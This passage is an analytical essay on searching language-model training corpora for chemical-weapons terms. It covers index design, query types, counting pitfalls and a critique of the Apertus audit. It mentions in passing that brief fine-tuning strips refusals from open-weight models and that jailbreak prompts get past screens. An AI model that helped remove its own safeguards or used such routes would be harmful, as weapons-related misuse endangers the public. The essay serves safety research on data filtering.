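# Searching language-model training data for chemical weapons instructions, and the limits of keyword search

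## Why developers search training text for weapons instructions

In a corpus audit, developers or outside researchers search a language model's training text to find out what it contains. They look for private data, copyrighted books, hate speech and, in a few cases, material on chemical weapons. Auditors usually list terms, such as the names of compounds, and count how often each one occurs. They or their readers then treat the counts as evidence of what information the model could give someone who wants to make a weapon. Whether the counts support that conclusion depends partly on how developers assemble the text and partly on assumptions that auditors cannot check by counting terms.

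### What a pretraining corpus is

A language model estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the preceding text. Developers first train it on that task alone, often over trillions of tokens of ordinary text. This stage is called pretraining, and the text is called the pretraining corpus. In later, much shorter stages, developers train the model to follow instructions, answer like an assistant and refuse some requests. A model gains most of its knowledge of chemistry and other subjects during pretraining.

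Web pages usually make up most of these corpora, which also include books, encyclopedias, research papers and computer code. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, crawl the web themselves. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007 and now releases a new one about every month. The snapshot released in October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages, or about 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The archive is not a copy of the whole web. Its crawler cuts off very long files, at 5 mebibytes since March 2025 and at 1 mebibyte before that (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

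Raw web pages make poor training text because much of their content is menus, advertising and repetition. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb, a public corpus of English text. They extracted the readable text from the page code, dropped sites on an adult-content blocklist, kept pages that a language detector scored as English, and removed pages that failed basic quality and repetition tests, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

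The team then removed repeated text, a step called deduplication. They broke each page into overlapping runs of five words, compared compact fingerprints of those runs, and kept one page from each cluster of near-copies, with settings that targeted pages at least 75% alike. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens. The team had first tried deduplicating across all the snapshots together, which left only 4 trillion tokens and gave little benefit. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that this earlier method kept was worse than the 90% it removed.

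The last filters, which leave a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, mostly check how a page's text is laid out. One removes a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, and another if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Apart from the blocklist of adult sites, the filtering steps have little to do with subject matter. The rule about short lines applies equally to a shopping list and a laboratory protocol, so the filters may remove a dangerous page by accident or keep one because it is written in full sentences.

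Developers also decide how much of each source to train on. For Olmo 3, an open model family, they began with 252.6 billion web documents, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Filtering rules like FineWeb's cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut them to 9.7 billion. The developers then thinned some sources and repeated others. Web pages on mathematics grew from 34 billion tokens in the pool to 152 billion in the final mix, while general web text shrank from 8.14 trillion to 4.51 trillion. The final mix had 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl and most of the rest from academic PDFs. Because a document that occurs once in the pool may be used in training several times or not at all, an auditor who searches the pool is counting something slightly different from what the model was trained on.

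### Mentions, chemistry and instructions

Several quite different kinds of text bring up the names of dangerous chemicals.

- **Mentions of a chemical weapon.** A history of the gas attacks at Ypres in 1915 is an example, and so are news reports and the treaty that bans such weapons. The reader learns that the weapons exist and what they did.
- **General chemistry.** A textbook chapter on how temperature affects the speed of a reaction belongs here. A weapon maker would need to know this, but so does anyone who makes aspirin or dye.
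- **Hazardous instructional text.** This tells a reader how to make or use a weapon. A manual with a complete procedure for producing a nerve agent would be an example.

The same chemical name can appear in texts ranging from general chemistry to weapons instructions, particularly when the compound also has an industrial use. A single document can also contain both kinds of material. For example, an academic paper may have ten pages of general chemistry and one paragraph that would help someone make a weapon.

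O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a classifier, a model that scores documents, to pick out text close to the knowledge behind biological weapons. They gathered 198,184 documents to train it, some near the dangerous subject, some ordinary biology and some general text. The ordinary biology matters because without it, a classifier could score well just by recognising biology. Searching for chemical names offers no comparable way to tell a weapons manual from a textbook.

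### Audits and filtering

An audit can describe what a corpus contains without changing it, whereas filtering removes documents or single tokens before training. Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but a developer can filter a corpus without publishing a description of what it contained.

Before training Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, its developers removed copyrighted material and data from sites that had opted out of AI crawling, masked email addresses and bank account numbers, and filtered toxic language in nine languages. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) then searched a large part of the resulting text for the names of chemical agents, among other things.

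The same term list can be used to filter training data or to audit it, but a false match has a different effect in each case. A filter that flags a harmless page removes a page of chemistry from the training data, while an audit that flags it overstates the count by one. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, which is sensible for a safety filter. An auditor who made the same choice would report an alarming count consisting largely of harmless pages.

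### Why open weights raise the stakes

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, ban users and withdraw the model. Developers of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, give up all of these controls on the day of release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's parameters later but cannot take them back once they are public. The developer also cannot see what people do with the copies.

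The refusals that a model learns after pretraining do not hold up well against anyone who has its parameters, because they can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of such training, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards. Attempts to erase knowledge after pretraining fare little better. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) observes that further training quickly restores what these methods removed, whereas filtering the corpus offers more resistance.

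That leaves the training data as the place where a developer can still make a lasting change. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) therefore calls the mapping and analysis of training data the "primary defense" for open models. The phrase overstates what a search can do, because a search helps only if the developer then removes what it finds or holds back the release.

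Closed models can also be misused because users find prompts that get past their screens, so the contents of their training data matter too. The largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, which is why Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A practical difficulty is that most open-weight releases do not include the training data.

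### From "the terms are there" to "the model can supply the instructions"

Audits can support two opposite conclusions. One of them starts from a positive result, and written out in full it goes like this:

1. The terms occur in the corpus.
2. The pages that match hold instructions.
3. There are enough of these pages for the model to learn from.
4. So the model can supply the instructions.

A count shows only that the terms occur. Well-known compounds, such as common industrial chemicals, are almost certain to appear somewhere in several trillion tokens. The count is more informative for an obscure name with few uses outside weapons.

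Somebody has to read at least a sample of the matching pages to find out whether they contain instructions. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues say that most mentions of the common compounds on their list would appear outside weapons instructions.

Even if some of the pages contain instructions, a model may not learn them. That depends partly on how often the content appears in its training data. Deduplication removes repeated copies, and Penedo and colleagues cite earlier findings that link it to less memorisation of training text. If a document has thousands of copies on the web, a model trained on only a few of them may therefore retain much less of it. Researchers also do not yet understand well how the contents of a corpus shape a model's behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this as a question for future work and cites evidence that harmful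 data in pretraining sometimes makes the resulting system safer and sometimes less safe.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "supply the instructions" may mean text that resembles a procedure or text that would work. The developers of a later, medium-sized Apertus model tested versions without its refusals and got realistic-looking output. However, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that nothing they examined was sufficient on its own or added to what is already on the web.

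### From "we found nothing" to "the model cannot"

The other inference starts from an empty search, or from a corpus out of which the developers have removed every match:

1. The search covered all the text on which the model trained.
2. Every relevant page would match at least one term.
3. The model could learn the content only from such pages.
4. So the model cannot supply the instructions.

O'Brien and colleagues reasonably hypothesize that an attacker will have a much harder time getting harmful behaviour out of a model that never learned unsafe knowledge in pretraining. *Position* (2026), an essay on how censors could reuse the methods of AI safety, contains a stronger version of this claim, that a model cannot generate information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt provides it. Those two exceptions are large for an open-weight model. Anyone can train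 it further, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

Full coverage is hard to achieve. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues argue that guaranteeing safety requires searching all the training data, but their own index, the largest of its type at the time, covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in Apertus's training data. Searching a public corpus such as FineWeb is not enough for a model that was also trained on books, PDFs or text in other languages. Only about 40% of Common Crawl documents passed FineWeb's test for English, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), and developers of multilingual models will also draw on the other 60%. Olmo 3 was trained on a further 100 billion tokens in a separate stage after pretraining, so even a complete search of its pretraining mix would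 not cover all its training data.

Making sure that a keyword search matches every relevant page is just as hard. A search for "aspirin" misses a page that uses only "acetylsalicylic acid", a misspelling, a trade name or a translation.

The premise that the model could learn the content only from such pages is the hardest to check. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that did not seem to be in their training data. The researchers may have overlooked fragments of that knowledge in documents about something else, since the paper also says that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. In that case, a better search would help. But the models may instead have worked it out from related material. A better search would not prevent that, because general chemistry would be part of the source, and no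 developer who wants a useful model will remove all general chemistry.

Arguing from absence is harder than arguing from presence. To argue from presence, an auditor needs to find enough pages with instructions, and can make progress by opening the pages that matched. An auditor arguing from absence has to show that the search covered all the text, that it caught every relevant page, and that such pages are the only way the model could have gained the knowledge. The pages that would refute those claims are the ones the search did not return. Refuting one inference also does not establish the other. If a critic shows that nearly all the matches in a corpus are news reports and safety sheets, the count is no longer alarming, but the model may still have learned the procedure from a page that used none of the search terms.

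## How a multi-trillion-token corpus is searched

Auditors first build a full-text index, a data structure that lets them search the corpus without reading several trillion tokens for every query, which would take far too long. The two main designs are the inverted index, which the Apertus auditors used, and the suffix array. The choice affects which spellings a search finds and what its counts mean.

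### The inverted index

An inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. It lists, for each word, the documents that contain it and the positions where it occurs. Take a corpus of three documents with one sentence each, the last of which has a spelling mistake:

- **A:** "The café sells aspirin tablets."
- **B:** "Aspirin in tablets outlasts aspirin in water."
- **C:** "She took an asprin tablet."

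Before storing the words, the search program runs the text through an analyser, a fixed series of clean-up steps. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed 1.5 terabytes of web text in four languages with a program called Elasticsearch. Their analyser works roughly as follows:

1. Strip out any page code.
2. Split the text into words and number them. Document A becomes The (1), café (2), sells (3), aspirin (4), tablets (5).
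3. Put everything in lower case, so that "Aspirin" becomes "aspirin".
4. Fold accented letters into plain ones, so that "café" becomes "cafe".
5. Drop very common English words ("stop words") such as "the", "in" and "an". The other words keep their numbers.
6. Cut each word back to its stem, so that "tablets" becomes "tablet" and "sells" becomes "sell".

The result is this index:

| Term | Document and position |
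| --- | --- |
| aspirin | A4, B1, B5 |
| asprin | C4 |
| cafe | A2 |
| outlast | B4 |
| sell | A3 |
| she | C1 |
| tablet | A5, B3, C5 |
| took | C2 |
| water | B7 |

To find "aspirin", the program looks up one row without reading the sentences. It runs the query through the same analyser, so a search for "Tablets" looks up "tablet" and also finds document C. These rules work better for ordinary prose than for chemical names, in which hyphens and numbers carry meaning.

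For a large corpus, the program splits the index into pieces called shards, searches them all and adds up the results. In the later Apertus project, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues needed about 144 hours to index 12.7 terabytes of English web text. All their indexing and searching, including trial runs, took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the model.

### One query, five query types

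Elasticsearch can run the same query in several ways. For "aspirin tablets", the five types that Altemir Marinas and colleagues describe give these results on the toy corpus:

| Query type | What a document must contain | Documents found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match | Either word | A, B, C |
| Exact phrase, slop 0 | "aspirin" directly followed by "tablet" | A |
| Exact phrase, slop 1 | The same, with at most one word between | A, B |
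| Exact term | The whole query as one unprocessed word | None |
| Fuzzy, both words required | Both words, allowing for small misspellings | A, B, C |
| Boolean AND | Both words, anywhere | A, B |

Slop is the gap a phrase query allows between its words. Matching Document B requires a slop of 1 because "in" stands between the two words, even though the analyser has dropped it from the index.

The exact-term query finds nothing because it looks for a single word and "aspirin tablets" is two. Auditors can easily misread this empty result, since lists of compounds usually include some multi-word names. A search for "tablets" alone would find A and B but miss C, because this query type doesn't match words by their stems.

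Fuzzy queries use edit distance, the number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another. "Asprin" is one insertion away from "aspirin", so a fuzzy query finds document C. A fuzzy query for "tablet" would also match "table", which is one deletion away, and return pages about furniture.

None of the five types matches by meaning, so all of them would miss a page that says only "a common painkiller". Elasticsearch ranks the matching documents and by default returns only the top ten. Its default ranking formula favours short documents in which the query's rarer words occur often, so those ten are not a representative sample of the matches.

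### How the query type changes the number of hits

Altemir Marinas and colleagues ran all five query types using entries from Weaponized Words, a dictionary of slurs and other abusive language. The averages below are for 53 queries on each index, or 52 for the fuzzy type.

| Query type | Average hits, Swiss German (389 MB index) | Average hits, German (400 GB index) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match | 210 | 7,755 |
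| Exact phrase | 21 | 7,590 |
| Exact term | 15 | 5,290 |
| Fuzzy | 520 | 8,637 |
| Boolean | 210 | 7,755 |

On the Swiss German index, the fuzzy queries found about 35 times as many pages as the exact-term queries. But some of these figures seem to be capped. By default, Elasticsearch counts hits accurately only up to 10,000 and reports a lower bound beyond that, according to Elastic's *The _search API* and its documentation for the older version 7, *Track total hits*.

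The German index is about a thousand times the size of the Swiss German one, yet match queries found only 37 times as many pages on average. The average page counts for match and phrase queries also differ tenfold on the Swiss German index but by only 2% on the German one. A cap of 10,000 pages per query would produce both patterns, because a term that occurs on millions of pages would reach the cap with either type of query. The French and Italian averages are also below 10,000 for every query type.

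The cap even shows up in the Swiss German figures. Multiplying each average by the number of queries gives 11,131 total hits for the match queries and 1,131 for the phrase queries, a difference of exactly 10,000. The simplest explanation is that the whole difference came from one entry that never occurs as a phrase but whose separate words are very common. The German list includes a three-word insult with "die", a German word for "the", in the middle. The analyser drops only English stop words, so a match query for that insult also returns pages that contain "die" but not the other two words.

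If that is right, a single entry accounts for the large gap between match and phrase queries on the small index, and the two types give the same results for everything else. The exact-term queries found 778 pages, about 31% fewer than the phrase queries, probably because they miss inflected forms. The boolean queries gave the same averages as the match queries on all four indexes. They were probably set to accept pages containing any of the words, since requiring all of them would have excluded most of the 10,000 extra pages.

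The averages for German, French and Italian are therefore best read as minimums, and they cannot be used to measure how much the query type matters. The later Apertus search does not seem to have had this limit. It returned 9.9 million hits for 31 German terms from the same dictionary, while a cap of 10,000 per term would have allowed at most 310,000. A time limit can also lower a count, because Elasticsearch reports only the hits it has collected when time runs out.

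Fuzzy queries are also slow. They averaged 3.5 seconds on the German index, compared with 0.19 seconds for match queries, although the report's abstract describes every search as taking under two seconds.

### Suffix arrays

A suffix array leaves out the stemming and the other clean-up steps. A suffix is the stretch of text from some position to the end. Document B has seven words and therefore seven suffixes, if each one starts at a word. In alphabetical order, ignoring capitals for simplicity, they are:

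| Starts at word | Suffix |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | aspirin in tablets outlasts aspirin in water |
| 5 | aspirin in water |
| 2 | in tablets outlasts aspirin in water |
| 6 | in water |
| 4 | outlasts aspirin in water |
| 3 | tablets outlasts aspirin in water |
| 7 | water |

The suffix array is the left-hand column: 1, 5, 2, 6, 4, 3, 7. Suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other, so counting "aspirin in" means finding the first and last rows that start with it. Here those are the top two rows, so the count is 2. The program finds each of these rows by binary search. It checks the middle row, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. For 1.4 trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 steps.

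In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. Each token takes up seven bytes, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the array. Counting how often a phrase occurs takes about 20 milliseconds on average, and no longer for a passage of 1,000 tokens than for a short phrase. The array entries also give the position of each occurrence, so an auditor can open the documents that contain the phrase.

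The search is fast, but it finds only exact matches. "Asprin" and "aspirin" are in different parts of the array, so each misspelling needs its own search. An inverted index handles misspellings more easily because the program can compare the query with a list of distinct words, which is far shorter than the corpus.

Combining terms is also harder because the array groups matches by the words that follow them, not by document. The program has to trace each match back to its document to find which documents contain both terms. Altemir Marinas and colleagues write that Infini-gram does not support AND, OR or NOT, but Liu and colleagues list AND and OR among its query types. When part of a combined query has more than 50,000 matches, the public version uses only a sample of them by default. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, this can produce a count of zero for a query as simple as "birds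 AND oil". An auditor who did not know this might conclude that no document contains both words.

Storage is another drawback, since a suffix array takes up several times as much space as the text. Storing an index of the whole internet with earlier methods would cost around $500,000 a month, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), in *Allen School researchers earn EMNLP Best Paper Award*. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, cut the index to 44% of the size of the text with a structure geneticists already used, called an FM-index. The FM-index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and a rearranged copy of the text. The copy lists the character that comes before each suffix, in the sorted order of the suffixes. This puts identical characters next to each other, so the copy compresses well, and the program can rebuild the original text and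 the missing entries from it.

The rebuilding makes searches slower. In an early version covering 46 terabytes, Xu and colleagues could count the occurrences of a string of up to ten characters in 0.4 seconds, but a 1,000-character string took 8 seconds on one corpus and 25 on another.

### Occurrences, documents and prevalence

Search tools report different kinds of count. For the word "aspirin" in the toy corpus, these are:

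- **Occurrence count:** 3, because the word appears once in A and twice in B.
- **Document count:** 2, because A and B contain it.
- **Prevalence:** 2 out of 3 documents, or 67%.

A fuzzy search would add the misspelling in C and raise the figures to 4, 3 and 100%.

Infini-gram counts occurrences. Infini-News, an index of news text at the University of Graz, also counts occurrences, defined as matched positions in the text. Elasticsearch's hit total is the number of matching documents. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues call their Apertus results raw occurrence counts, but the caption of their results table describes them as document counts.

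Adding the document counts for different terms can overstate the number of matching documents, because a document that contains several of the terms is counted once for each. In a corpus of three documents, if "aspirin" appears in two and "tablet" in all three, the counts add up to five. For a long list of related terms, the sum may be far larger than the number of documents that match.

The choice between a count and a prevalence also affects how alarming a result sounds. Infini-gram's corpora hold about 6 billion documents, so a term found in 0.1% of them would appear in about 6 million. Prevalence is needed to tell how common a subject is, while a count is more useful for judging how often the term came up in a model's training.

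Duplicates complicate both figures. One of the sources for Apertus deliberately includes up to eight copies of good pages. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found that about 68% of the documents in the European-language part were duplicates. They built an index that keeps only one copy of each document, so a page that appears eight times in the training text counts once.

### From C4 to the indexes of 2026

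In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues built an Elasticsearch index of C4, an English web corpus. In 2023, Aleksandra Piktus and colleagues built a search tool for ROOTS, the multilingual corpus used to train BLOOM, and were the first to offer both exact and fuzzy search. Yanai Elazar and colleagues then applied Elasticsearch to several corpora at once in *What's In My Big Data?*. The newest large tool is *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which extends suffix arrays to find both exact matches and passages with similar wording.

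| Tool | Year | Text covered | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 index | 2021 | 156 billion tokens | Inverted index |
| ROOTS search tool | 2023 | 1.6 TB | Exact and fuzzy search |
| What's In My Big Data | 2024 | 35 TB | Inverted index |
| Infini-gram | 2024 | 5 trillion tokens | Suffix array |
| Infini-gram mini | 2025 | 83 TB | FM-index |
| Apertus index | 2025 | 8.6 trillion tokens | Inverted index |
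| *SoftMatcha 2* | 2026 | 1.4 trillion tokens | Suffix array with similar wording |

Some of these sizes are in bytes and others in tokens, which makes them hard to compare. Xu and colleagues give 35 terabytes for What's In My Big Data. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues say their own index is four times as large, which would put What's In My Big Data at only about 2 trillion tokens. The Pile, an older public corpus, has about 380 billion tokens in 1.3 terabytes. At that ratio, 35 terabytes would be around 10 trillion tokens, and the 83 terabytes of Infini-gram mini would be more than 20 trillion.

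Infini-gram mini is therefore probably the largest of these indexes, and the thesis *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* calls it the largest body of searchable text in the open-source community. But much of it consists of Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. The Apertus index is smaller but more useful for auditing Apertus, because it covers text the developers selected for that model.

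Even so, the index was built in 2025 and cannot include the latest pretraining data for the newest version, Apertus 1.5. The data summary gives 28 April 2026 as the cutoff for that data (Apertus, 2026). CSCS, the Swiss supercomputing centre, announced the release on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026).

Recent tools have improved more in flexibility than in size. *SoftMatcha 2* can search 1.4 trillion tokens for similar wording, and 95% of its searches finish within about 0.28 seconds. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) combines two indexes to find out whether a model's training data contain the answer to a question. It first runs a keyword search, and a language model judges whether the returned documents are relevant. If none are, a second search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.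 This could find the page about "a common painkiller", but it requires running every passage of the corpus through a model first.

### Searching everything or taking a sample

Auditors can also examine a small part of the corpus closely. In 2021, Alexandra Luccioni and Joseph Viviano analysed 1% of Common Crawl's files, about 81 gigabytes, because their hardware could not handle more. Sai Krishna Mendu and colleagues used a million random web pages in 2025.

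Samples work well for common content. Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech on 2–6% of pages, depending on the method. If the true share is 2%, a random sample of a million pages will normally give an estimate within about 0.03 percentage points of that, so searching billions more pages would add little.

Chemical weapons instructions are likely to be very rare in a training corpus. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a corpus of 6 billion contain them. A random sample of a million documents would include 0.17 of these on average, and it would miss all of them about 85% of the time. If the sample contained none, the upper limit on their prevalence, at 95% confidence, would be about 3 in a million, or 18,000 documents in the whole corpus. A 1% sample would hold 60 million documents and would almost certainly include some of the 1,000, but it would still miss about 990.

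A sample is small enough for an auditor to run a slow classifier on every page, or even read them all, and so the auditor may notice a dangerous page that contains none of the listed terms. A full keyword search is better at finding rare terms. The two methods work best together, with an auditor searching the whole corpus and then reading a random selection of the matches.

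## The Apertus search for chemical weapons terms

The main published search for chemical weapons terms in a training corpus covers text used to train the Apertus models. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld, Kucherenko and Kucharavy released it in October 2025. They searched for 17 terms and counted about 3 million matching documents in English, plus smaller numbers in seven other languages. They published only the counts, which don't show what kind of pages contain the terms.

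### The term list and the corpus

The 17 terms come from a published book about chemical weapons. Some name ordinary substances such as glycerine, which is in soap and skin cream, while others name agents with few uses outside weapons. For comparison, the auditors searched for words from two lists of abusive language, Weaponized Words and a list of obscene words originally compiled by the stock-photo company Shutterstock.

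According to the developers' technical report, *Apertus* (2025), they filtered the corpus for toxicity by removing the 5% of web documents that scored highest in each language. The filter's classifiers were trained to recognise bias, violence and abuse, not dangerous chemistry. The developers did not apply the filter to the English text that makes up more than half of the index, because another classifier had already selected it for educational content.

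The auditors estimate that their work used less than 0.1% of the computing power used for training, which is probably too low. They used 7,741 node hours on the Alps supercomputer. Each node has four GPUs, so that is about 31,000 GPU hours, or about 0.5% of the roughly 6 million used to train the larger Apertus model. The mistake may come from the electricity estimate, where the auditors assumed that a node draws 560 watts, while the developers use that figure for each of the four modules in a node. Even at 0.5%, anyone who can afford to train the model could also pay for a search like this.

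### Counts by language

According to the auditors, each figure below is the number of documents, in millions, that contain at least one term from a list. A dash means they give no count.

| Language of the list | Chemical terms | Weaponized Words | Obscene words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 2.96 | 1,245.8 | 661.6 |
| German | 0.58 | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| Italian | 0.23 | 1.6 | 18.5 |
| Spanish | 0.22 | – | – |
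| Portuguese | 0.22 | – | – |
| French | 0.12 | 16.8 | 202.5 |
| Dutch | 0.12 | – | – |
| Serbo-Croatian | 0.04 | – | – |

In English, the Weaponized Words list produced about 420 times as many matches as the chemical terms. If each match is a separate document, the list flags nearly a quarter of the English text, all of which a classifier had selected as educational. Most of the flagged text is unlikely to be abuse. The three most common entries from the obscene list are "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", with 252 million matches together, and the most common Weaponized Words in other languages include the ordinary verbs for dying and killing. The auditors accept that developers could not remove all such words without badly damaging the model.

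The auditors interpret the chemical counts in a similar way, since the highest are for three compounds that the public knows well. They are more worried about the rarer names, which they call "unequivocally connected" to the synthesis of chemical weapons. These names also had substantial counts outside English, and the auditors conclude that developers need to check their data in every language.

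"Unequivocally" is too strong for at least one of the two rare names given as examples, because that name also appears in research on drinking-water treatment. But the distinction between common and rare names is sensible, and an auditor could realistically read a few hundred pages that mention an obscure agent.

### Pages counted under several languages

The language labels in the table can be misleading because a word on one language's list may be an ordinary word in another language. The French list of obscene words has 202.5 million matches, more than ten times as many as the German or Italian list. Three words account for 189.6 million of them. One is "con", which is an insult in French but means "with" in Spanish and Italian. Another is "bitte", which is crude in French but means "please" in German.

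The most likely explanation is that the auditors ran the French list on an index that combines many European languages. They did build such an index, and the French list could also match polite wording on a German web page.

The chemical counts suggest the same thing. Aspirin is "aspirina" in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and "aspirine" in French and Dutch. The names of several common chemicals follow the same grouping once the search program has removed the accents. So do the counts, which are 0.23, 0.22 and 0.22 million for Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, and 0.12 million each for French and Dutch. Separate searches of Spanish and Portuguese pages would be unlikely to give such similar numbers, since there is much more Spanish text on the web.

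This pattern also suggests that the auditors translated the terms, since searching the shared index for the English names each time would have given all seven other languages the same count. But a page that mentions one of these chemicals in Spanish may well be counted under Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Adding up the rows would therefore overstate the number of matching pages, and a language's row is a poor measure of how much such text exists in that language.

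This problem weakens the warning about rare names but does not refute it. The European index covers non-English pages, so a match there is probably on a page that an English-only audit would have missed, although the counts don't show which language the page is in.

The chemical lists also cover only eight of the corpus's 1,811 languages. There is no list for Russian or Chinese, although both have a great deal of text online. The auditors built another index for languages outside the European group, and their indexing speeds suggest that it holds about 0.9 billion documents. They report no chemical counts for any major language in that index.

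### A rough prevalence

A count of 2.96 million documents is hard to interpret without knowing how many documents the auditors searched. Their indexing statistics allow an estimate. They processed the English text at 10,296 documents per second for 143.7 hours:

10,296 × 143.7 × 3,600 ≈ 5.3 billion documents

On that basis, about one English document in 1,800 contains a listed term, or 0.06%.

The total is plausible. *Apertus* reports 4.8 trillion tokens for this part of the corpus, which works out at about 900 tokens per document. That is roughly the same length as the 4-kilobyte average Altemir Marinas and colleagues used in their earlier work on one snapshot of FineWeb.

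The number of matches is less certain, because the auditors may have added up separate counts for each term. If every matching page contained all 17 terms, the prevalence would be as low as about one in 31,000. The real figure must be much closer to one in 1,800, because few pages would mention the whole list.

Duplicates affect the count more than the prevalence. A page that stayed online for years can appear in FineWeb many times, and the auditors removed duplicates from most of the European text but apparently not from the English. This inflates the English count relative to the others.

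The same calculation gives about 890 million documents for the European index. If no page counts under two languages, the seven non-English lists match 1.53 million of them, or one in about 600. If the German list matches every page that the other lists match, the total is 0.58 million, or one in about 1,500. In both cases, the listed terms are more common in the European text than in the English. This comparison is very rough, because the developers selected the two sets of pages differently and the deduplication differs, but it is a reason to doubt the auditors' remark that languages with less text online contain less harmful content. The auditors base that remark on raw counts, and a smaller collection will have fewer matches even at the same prevalence.

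The estimate applies only to English pages that a classifier scored as at least somewhat educational, which make up roughly a third of FineWeb. Chemistry lessons and encyclopedia-style articles are probably more common among these pages than on the web as a whole, so prevalence in an unselected crawl could well be lower.

Readers also cannot tell from prevalence how many of the matching pages contain instructions. The published counts are compatible with a rate of one match in a thousand, which would mean about 3,000 such pages in the English text, or one in a million, which would mean about three.

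### How much training text the search missed

The auditors indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used for Apertus, or 57%. This figure is a little misleading because the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, may never have been trained on some of the indexed pages. The developers trained the models in stages, and the auditors indexed the text available for Stage 1. The datasets listed for that stage in *Apertus* add up to 8.64 trillion tokens, but the developers moved the larger model to the next stage after training it on 5 trillion.

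However, the later stages reused many of the indexed datasets. The table below gives estimates of how much of the larger model's training text came from them. These estimates assume that each dataset contributed text in proportion to its size, and they count subsets of indexed datasets as indexed.

| Stage | Tokens read | Estimated share from indexed datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 trillion | 100% |
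| 2 | 4 trillion | 55% |
| 3 | 3 trillion | 54% |
| 4 | 1.5 trillion | 43% |
| 5 | 1.5 trillion | 40% |
| All | 15 trillion | 67% |

About a third of the model's training tokens, or 5 trillion, therefore came from datasets that the auditors did not index. Some of those pages would be in the index anyway, because the datasets are overlapping selections from the same web crawls. The largest unindexed dataset is FineWeb-HQ, which has 4.1 trillion tokens and which the developers describe as structured and knowledge-rich. The next largest is DCLM-Edu, an educational selection with 1.6 trillion. The developers also added 33 billion tokens of Wikipedia in the last stage.

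A chemical name in these kinds of text is likely to come with an explanation. They also appear late in training, when the developers were moving to their best data. An auditor with enough computing power to search only part of a corpus might do better to start with the final stages, which are much smaller. The pools for Stages 4 and 5 have about 3 trillion tokens each, and most of those tokens are in both pools.

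### Reading the matches

The auditors do not report reading any of the pages that matched the chemical terms. They write that most mentions of the common compounds "would occur" outside weapons instructions, which seems to be a reasonable expectation rather than a finding.

They had the means to check, because the search program that three of them had built for the earlier FineWeb report returns a snippet of text around each match. The snippets printed in that report show how much context matters. One search was for the false claim "vaccines cause autism" in English pages selected for educational content. Of the nine snippets that Altemir Marinas and colleagues print, only two endorse the claim. The rest are denials, questions about whether it is true, or reports on court cases about it. A search for a German phrase meaning "shut up" returned a joke encyclopedia, a site of humorous sayings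 and a shop selling a mug.

These were the top-ranked results, not a random sample, so they do not give an error rate for either query. But a quick read shows that the number of pages matching "vaccines cause autism" is not the number spreading misinformation. Similar snippets for the chemical terms would have been more informative than the totals, though publishing them with their web addresses, as the earlier report did, would have been a bad idea.

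If an auditor read a random sample of 300 English matches and found no instructions, the true share of matches containing instructions could still be as high as 1%, or about 30,000 documents. The sample would confirm that the great majority of matches are harmless, but it would not rule out a few dangerous pages, which may be the only ones that matter.

The auditors could also have searched for passages from the book that supplied the terms. They timed phrase queries of up to 300 words, so their index could handle long extracts. In the earlier report, 300-word passages from the Swiss German text matched 99.5% of the time. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer program that tests whether a given text appears, in part or in full, in a large web corpus. Finding passages from a weapons manual would be much stronger evidence of hazardous instructional text than finding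 any number of pages that mention its ingredients, but finding none would rule out only that book.

### The claim that an index can ensure safety

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues claim that full-text indexes can "ensure previously inaccessible jailbreak-agnostic LLM safety". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The idea is that no jailbreak can extract text that wasn't in the model's training data.

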